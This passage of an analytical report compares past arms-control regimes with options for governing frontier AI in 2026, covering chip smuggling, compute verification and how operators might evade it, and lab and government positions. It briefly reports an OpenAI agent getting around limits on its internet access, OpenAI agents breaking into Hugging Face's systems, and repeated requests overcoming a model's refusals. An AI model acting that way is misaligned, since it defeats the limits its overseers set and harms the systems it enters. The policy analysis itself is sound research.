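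Both models did fairly well at predicting when a regime would become more effective, but missed every case in which one became less effective. That is a serious limitation for anyone worried about exits like Japan's in 1934. The databases also contain almost no evidence about military value, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only arms-control regime in either of them.

### The 2022 review of treaties

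Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reached a gloomier conclusion from a wider range of treaties. They found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Trade and finance treaties consistently worked. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable intended effect.

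In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only adjustable feature linked to success in treaties outside trade and finance. They found no such link for complaint procedures, oversight or transparency. This weakens the case that verification makes treaties work, although oversight in a human-rights treaty may mean reading a government's report rather than inspecting a factory.

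*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published protocol, listed in advance the comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of parties. This strengthens the review's findings somewhat, because the researchers did not choose these comparisons after seeing which gave interesting results.

But the evidence on enforcement is very limited. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had them. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore rests on two treaties. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these treaties worked with or without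 them. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the apparently ineffective treaties may lack rigorous studies. Their method also makes it hard to compare the size of effects. To combine results in different units, they converted each into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore score as highly as a large effect in a small one. This may have raised the scores of trade treaties, because governments record trade in great detail.

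The review included only quantitative studies, which also matters. Young observed in 2011 that quantitative case studies, often by economists, tend to cast doubt on whether environmental regimes matter, while political scientists' qualitative studies tend to support the view that they do. He suspected that attitudes in the two disciplines partly explained the difference. Excluding qualitative studies removes some wishful thinking, but it also removes records of a government cancelling a programme because of a treaty, which are often the best evidence in arms control.

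Another problem is that the 2022 review combines such different subjects. Breitmeier and colleagues had already warned that theories which work for trade and the environment seem much less useful for human rights. The treaty with the worst results in the review was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards. A government would struggle to get those rewards without complying if the treaty let inspectors count its missiles. The review is therefore weak evidence about any particular technology treaty, though it does give good reason not to assume that a treaty works just because it exists.

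Poirier also says that treaties negotiated by roughly five or fewer countries seemed to have more effect. This is better evidence than the seventeen cases that having few key actors helps, though small groups may also contain countries that already agree.

### Why seventeen cases cannot separate eight conditions

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Seventeen regimes can cover at most 17 of these combinations, so at least 239 have no example. Only seven of the regimes have codes for all eight conditions. Some regimes also have the same yes-or-no codes but different outcomes. For example, if "partly met" counts as no, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the encryption controls both met none of the conditions, but one got a moderate grade and the other a low one.

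The best result in the table, the one for separability, could also be due to chance. If separability had no effect and its four "not met" codes were spread randomly over the seventeen regimes, all four would fall on failures about 3% of the time. But with eight unrelated conditions to check, the chance that at least one would show a result this strong could be as high as 21%.

Governments also tend to regulate a technology when they think they can succeed, which can hide the effect of a condition. Suppose there are 100 dangerous technologies, half with low military value and half with high. Governments try to control 30 of the first group and succeed with 15. In the second group they try only the five most promising cases and succeed with three. A researcher who studied only the attempts would find success rates of 50% and 60%, and might conclude that military value doesn't make control harder.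 Yet governments would have controlled 30% of the technologies with low military value and only 6% of those with high military value. Something similar may explain why military value seems unimportant in the table.

People looking for models add further selection bias by favoring institutions that survived. According to Hatz, proposals for international AI institutions draw on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the European physics laboratory CERN, both of which still exist. Abandoned proposals are easier to overlook, which is one reason to keep the Baruch Plan in the comparison.

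Hindsight also affects the codes. Anyone who codes the submarine protocol knows that it failed, so they may judge its rules less workable. Using documents from before the decision helps but cannot remove this knowledge. Even expert coders disagree with each other. Breitmeier and colleagues compared regimes that were in both databases and found that the coders often differed on how powerful the pushers were.

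A regime can also create the conditions that later seem to explain its success, as the Montreal Protocol did between 1987 and 1992. Someone who used only the 1992 codes would conclude that the treaty succeeded because it started with good conditions. The same problem arises with knowledge in the databases, since regimes that improved understanding of a problem also tended to be more effective.

The grading creates a bias in the other direction, because favourable conditions can make restraint so likely that a treaty adds little. Gas and blinding lasers each met four conditions, but their regimes have low grades because armies might well have avoided the weapons anyway.

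### Which conclusions survive

Even in a small and biased sample, one counterexample refutes the claim that a condition guarantees success. The Baruch Plan failed even though there were few key actors, and the submarine protocol failed even though compliance was verifiable. The encryption controls lacked many of the conditions, so it is unclear from that case which absence mattered most.

Comparisons within a single regime are more reliable than the totals because most other conditions stay the same. They support three claims: good substitutes speed up a phase-out, compliance is higher with rules that inspectors can easily check, and states are more likely to leave a ban when they come to need the weapon. Each claim rests on very few comparisons.

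The case for separability also holds if we count the absence of attacks as success, whatever its cause. The Geneva Protocol and the blinding-laser ban would then become successes. Every success would still have at least partial separability, while four of the six remaining failures would have none. The case for expert agreement would weaken, because the Geneva Protocol would be a success without it. The environmental databases still give good reason to think that understanding a problem helps, though perhaps less so when the problem is a weapon.

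The number of conditions a regime meets is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. The successes fully met an average of 2.6 of the eight conditions and the failures 1.9, a small difference that partly reflects how many conditions were not coded. The recombinant DNA pause met none and worked because it required little, so any assessment of a new proposal against the conditions also needs to consider how much the proposal requires.

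## Advanced AI: number of actors, verification and separability

According to Hatz, critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and depends heavily on private developers. These objections concern separability, verifiability and the number of key actors, respectively. How serious they are depends on whether the rules are meant to govern the frontier or deny a capability. Governing the frontier means controlling how companies train and release the most capable models of the time. Denying a capability means keeping a given skill, such as breaking into computer networks, away from everyone who might misuse it, even after newer models have overtaken the first one that had it.

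### Counting the key actors

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score for each AI model. In its May 2026 data, at least four companies had models that scored above 155: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, all American. The best Chinese models, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, scored between about 150 and 152. With xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China, whose 2025 models scored about 147, the total is nine developers in two countries.

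Even fewer companies control the supply chain. Nvidia's chips dominate AI data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for printing the finest circuits. Two governments could regulate all nine developers, and a few other governments could cut off the supply of new chips.

The first argument for a lower score is that other developers catch up quickly. An open-weight model has published trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. If the leading companies paused for a year, several others would have time to reach the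 frontier, so they would have to join the pause too.

Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scored 20 points higher. A follower already knows what is possible and can train its model partly on a leader's outputs, so a company with DeepSeek's budget would not necessarily be able to lead the field. But a regime that tries to deny a capability has to stop followers too.

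Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Once such a model is public, nobody can identify everyone who has a copy.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which should limit the number of key actors. Smuggling weakens this control. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small Californian computer company. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping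 Nvidia chips to China* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024.

One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 chips if each server held eight. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 8,500 of them could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 in about two weeks. It would actually take longer because some of the servers held an older chip, but one smuggling operation of this size would still be enough to create a capable follower.

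By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The United States also approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data cited in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Approved chips do not always ship, but a government's own licensing decisions may loosen the limit on supply more than smuggling does.

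Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

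The rule's limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of full speed, that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over five months. The rule may therefore slow the development of new frontier models in rented data centres, but a developer willing to wait several months could still match an existing model.

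The condition of few key actors is met for governing frontier AI, but not for denying a capability. Under a treaty, frontier governance would still meet the condition with more than ten developers, because two governments could bind nearly all of them. A voluntary agreement among companies would be much closer to the limit on the number of actors.

### Counting data centres and chips

A regime for AI would have to check that data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has hidden data centres or chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to do this. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues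 conclude that states could eventually rely on these methods, but that operators will probably be able to evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

Large data centres are the easiest part to see. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling equipment draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A site that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A group of 750 chips needs only about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six methods. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but their images do not show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

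Inspectors could also count chips by serial number. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate site visits as highly effective but costly, and checks of export documents as weak because documents can be forged. Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder who has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for equipment already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works.

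Another proposal is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of the chips in a country had gone missing, a random request for 60 chips would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Nuclear inspectors sample sealed containers in a similar way, but no government has tried this with chips, and it would require a register of who owns each one.

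Nuclear arms control offers another model for keeping such a register. Wasil and colleagues describe how the START I treaty let each side keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could similarly count new advanced chips as they leave the factory, because so few factories make them. Chips already in use would have to be counted separately.

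A chip's location is easier to check once the chip is running. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it as the sender. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. They cite an estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to write and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. An operator could still distort the timing by using unusual network routes or taking over the trusted servers, and the method cannot locate a chip sitting unused in a warehouse.

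### Checking what the chips compute

Knowing where the chips are still leaves the problem of what they are doing. One proposal is a form of accounting similar to the one nuclear inspectors use:

unexplained compute = (chips × speed × share of speed used × time) − declared compute

A data centre running 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ calculations. If inspectors' estimate of that total could be wrong by a tenth, the operator could hide about 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than GPT-4's training run used. Inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error in the total can hide a significant amount of material.

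Better sensors might reduce the error. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws while training models, serving users and running other programs. The data include training that the experimenters hid inside work declared as serving users. This is a useful bench test, but a state with a large data centre could design its programs to mislead the sensors.

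Other devices are mostly still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but offers only a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of verification mechanisms built into chips, such as meters that count a chip's calculations. These devices would also have to protect the models and data they observe. Otherwise, states would refuse them for the same reasons the United States rejected visits to its biological defence laboratories.

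| What inspectors would check | State of the method in late 2026 | Closest nuclear or chemical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | In use from outside | Satellite counts of missile silos |
| Number of chips | Visits in use; random returns only proposed | Counting fuel rods and sealed containers |
| Location of chips | Basic prototype; commercial version in development | Seals and cameras between visits |
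| Content of a training run | Early tests; most devices unbuilt | Comparing a chemical plant's records and equipment with its declaration |
| Better training methods | No reliable method | None; inspectors track materials more than ideas |
| Use of a published model | No general method | None for weapons; closest to tracing germs that anyone can grow |

### What would stay hidden

Even a perfect count of chips would slowly become less useful as algorithms improve. A better training method, which may be a few pages of code, lets the same chips produce a more capable model. The compute needed for a dangerous model therefore keeps shrinking, whereas nuclear inspectors can keep using the same few kilograms of plutonium as their measure of one bomb.

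Some proposals would therefore restrict AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that scans everything users and models write for signs of forbidden research. Many companies already scan for other misuse, so extending the scans to forbidden research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scans cover every use of the model would be much harder.

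A developer could also split a training run among many small sites. The sites have to exchange results constantly, so distance and slow connections make training less efficient, but each site may look like an ordinary data centre. Finished models are even harder to track, because copying one takes no factory or raw material, and a private owner can run it without sending any data outside.

The verifiability condition is not met, though there is a reasonable case for rating it as partly met, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips for months and many skilled employees, any of whom might reveal them. However, the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until senior scientists defected, and the Lui case came to court two years or more after the alleged shipments. At present no AI treaty gives one state the right to inspect another's data centres, and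 no proven device could show inspectors what the chips were computing. A secret training run in a known data centre might therefore go unnoticed for years.

### Where a rule could draw the line

Harmful and useful cyber capabilities are hard to separate because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that an attacker could use it. A rule could try to separate harmful from useful AI by training compute, measured capability, use or user.

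*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) prefers a limit on training compute. Compute can be measured, so a regulator could act before a dangerous model exists, whereas capability tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above that threshold but that DeepSeek-V3.2, a far more capable model, is below it.

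Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that progress will make any fixed compute limit obsolete. They suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a new model reaches a given level of ability with less compute. A lower limit would cover more developers, so the condition that there are few key actors would be harder to meet, and it would restrict more harmless work. Regulators also cannot use compute to distinguish a model for attacking networks from one for designing medicines.

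Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

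A legal limit based on such tests would therefore depend on which test the regulator chose. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get their best performance. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but rates it well below the strongest closed American models. A regulator cannot tell from either set of tests whether the model's next user will be an attacker.

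A rule on use would forbid attacks and leave defence alone. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later version of GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. Defenders also study published fixes, so a request to analyse one could come from an attacker or a defender. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

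The remaining option is to restrict who can use a model, and closed developers went furthest with this in 2026. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws, and OpenAI offered fuller cyber functions to users it had vetted. Such restrictions leave most other uses of AI unaffected and give defenders a head start. A closed developer can also watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses these options, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but that repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal.

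A closed model's head start lasts only until an open-weight model catches up. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capability. American export controls on encryption failed in a similar way. The US government's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk has the same weakness, since it covers only closed models so far, according to The Next Web.

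The separability condition is partly met for governing frontier AI. A limit on training compute or a rule on access can set a workable boundary, but a compute limit also blocks valuable models, and an access rule fails if a developer publishes the weights. The condition is not met for denying cyber capability, because attackers and defenders rely on the same models and skills and differ only in how they use them.

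| Condition | Governing the frontier | Denying a given capability | Fact that would change the frontier code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Not met | It would fall if frontier training became cheap enough for developers in more than ten countries |
| Verifiability | Not met | Not met | It would rise to partly met if states admitted inspectors whose equipment had reliably caught hidden training in a working data centre |
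| Separability | Partly met | Not met | It would rise to met if developers could permanently remove a dangerous skill from a model without losing its main useful ones |

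## Advanced AI: military value, substitutes, industry, governments and experts

Two governments and about nine companies could in principle govern frontier AI, although nobody could yet verify that they were following the rules. Their willingness to do so depends on what they would lose and how dangerous they think the technology is. The codes below apply to governing the frontier, not to denying a capability.

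### What armed forces would give up

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US armed forces to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil website, meant for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, now offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

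A dispute with Anthropic revealed more about how the military uses frontier models. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which organises intelligence for American commanders, relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into language models, which helped them identify targets and write summaries for their superiors, according to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*. The military also used Claude in operations relating to Iran.

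Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. About eight months later it said it had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind the frontier, leaving soldiers worse off (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The military therefore doesn't depend on any one company, but it wants access to whichever model is best at the time.

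American officials describe the main drawback of restraint as losing the lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead", and that American labs at the frontier were its best defence against attacks using Chinese models. President Trump, using his preferred term for AI, said in September, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

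China's aims are harder to document from official statements. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

There is some evidence that current models have less military value than these statements suggest. One American official warned against overselling the technology. GenAI.mil didn't let its users build AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, or connect a model to their email. Much of its use is probably for ordinary office work. A pause in both countries would also leave each army with the models it already has.

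But that would reassure a government only if it trusted the other side to pause too, and a secret training run could go unnoticed for years. The condition of low military value is not met, because the officials who would decide on restraint treat the lead itself as essential. The condition could be rated as partly met on the grounds that human analysts can still identify targets, which gives a great power other means to the same end, but the lower code applies when the evidence fits two.

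### Whether existing and narrower systems would do

If a rule restricts the next generation of models, the most obvious substitute is the current generation. Anthropic reports that in a four-week trial with 34 developers at state agencies in Utah, 71% said Claude had saved them at least 20 hours, about an eighth of their working time. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the figures. The trial tested a product already on sale, which would remain available if training stopped.

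Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in November that models now have enough intelligence but lack specialised know-how, connections to other systems and opportunities to experiment. He meant this as a warning that AI will soon surpass people in every field. But if he is right, users could also get much more out of today's models by connecting them better, without anyone training a more intelligent one.

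Narrow systems can cover some scientific uses. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists design medicines, but it cannot write software or break into a network. Many companies also adapt small models to their own work. Small models aren't necessarily safe, though, because users who download them can remove their safeguards.

Less autonomous systems would slow users down. An American official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid subscription to Claude, what would take four hours on government systems. The comparison comes from one anonymous person, and the two systems differed in more than their autonomy. The slowdown would be smaller for tasks in which a person has to check every step anyway.

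Advanced AI may have no substitute for some uses. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says he has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Other mathematicians have yet to check the proof, according to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the proof holds, stopping at today's frontier could mean giving up discoveries that narrower systems would not make. An older model may also be inadequate for defending against an attacker who has a better one. The substitutes condition is therefore partly met.

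### What the companies have asked for

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei followed this on 30 November with proposals for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to independent audits, let outside evaluators work inside their labs, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block a training run or a release.

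The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Each lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but small firms cannot. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, they would use about 0.02% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November, but most of the budget of a start-up with $25 million.

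The objection is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it doesn't explain the whole proposal. A compulsory wait between models would most restrict the labs that release them fastest, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be very unlikely to ask for a rule that let the government stop its own training runs. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements, but AI developers have no comparable product whose sales would rise if frontier training slowed.

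### What the companies have done

The earlier test for regulatory capture was how a regulator decides when safety conflicts with a firm's interests. No American regulator yet has the power Amodei wants to give one, so the best available evidence is what companies give up voluntarily.

Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next top model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It has also put off going public this year while it works on safety, as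 Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

These steps disadvantage the companies, but probably not enough to make them lose their position in the market. A six-week delay would use up just over a third of the four-month lead over open-weight models that Epoch AI estimated for early 2026. But Anthropic's closest rivals are other closed developers, and against them even six weeks may matter.

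In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, it called for rules that would bind everyone. The two positions are consistent if the company is willing to slow down only when others do, but the policy change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

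Meta's position is mixed. Wang warned that people could hardly control AI that improved itself without limits, and Meta delayed its Muse model for months. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wants all labs to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to self-improving AI. But Meta also raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2026 from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. New data centres could serve customers, as Zuckerberg proposes, or train larger models.

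Political spending is split the same way. In 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

### Could the labs restrain themselves?

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research held partly because it was short and had a planned end. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days also has the advantage of a definite length. His company's delay is less definite, since he says he'll extend it if he isn't satisfied with its security by January. OpenAI's thresholds have no dates and depend on proofs of safety that perhaps nobody can supply.

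The other circumstances are less favorable to a voluntary pause than they were in 1974. The biologists had no product to sell, while Anthropic now answers to shareholders who have just invested billions. A lab can't easily tell whether a rival has paused. The biologists feared that Congress would regulate them if they didn't act, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay the United States had passed no new law on the subject. A company that broke a voluntary agreement would risk little besides its reputation.

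The labs' own employees may be a stronger source of pressure. According to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. They know the models well, and many would lose money if their employers slowed down. They could also quit or tell outsiders about a violation, though neither is certain to stop a company.

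The condition of industry support is partly met. The leading labs ask for binding rules, which is more than most chemical companies did before the Montreal Protocol, but they have so far accepted only voluntary ones. The condition would be coded as met if the labs continued to back a specific bill once its costs were clear.

### Washington and Beijing

The voluntary rules date from 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

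- Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work
- An independent external auditor or evaluator
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord prescribes no testing method and names no common auditor, so each company chooses its own. The accord also contains nothing about slowing AI development, so a company could comply fully while training larger models as fast as it could. Downs and colleagues warned that this kind of compliance is little evidence of a regime's effect. Trump called the accord morally binding, and its text leaves open the possibility that the measures might one day become law.

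Trump's statements on stronger AI rules have varied. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day he announced that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, would create "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

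Xi's public position is more favourable to restraint. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But he didn't offer to limit the training of Chinese models or to admit inspectors, so his statement is weak evidence of what China would accept.

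The summit's most specific result concerns the military use of AI. Bessent said the two presidents agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle what counts as a major action. The agreement also leaves both countries free to build more capable models.

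The American and Chinese governments both have reasons to avoid a limit on training. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and China might object to it much as Japan objected to its lower ratio of battleships. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks (VOA). The American government has less to fear from a freeze, but it says it wants to extend its lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes him readier to talk. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

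Great-power backing is not met, because neither the United States nor China has accepted any rule that would restrict its own training of frontier models. The accord, the promised guardrails and the new channel for reporting incidents support a rating of partly met. The United States also enforces a limit on China by restricting its access to advanced chips. A signed agreement that limits both countries, even without inspectors, would raise the rating to partly met.

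### What the experts agree on

Experts agree more that a risk exists than on how large it is. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was around 5%, and most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer.

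The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also finds that specialists disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. They disagree less about misuse and accidents, since AI agents have already broken into computer systems. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that some specialists accept that an AI failure in a power grid, for example, would be serious, but see little scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence.

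Estimates of timing are even further apart. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Such a large difference from a change in wording suggests that the answers are not precise forecasts. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

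Experts disagree most about the remedy. The 2023 survey found broad support for more safety research, but no agreement on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The people now calling for restraint also propose different remedies. Amodei wants audits and waiting periods, Altman wants limits on intelligence, and Zuckerberg wants companies to use their computing power differently. Each proposal would require different measurements and a different kind of regulator.

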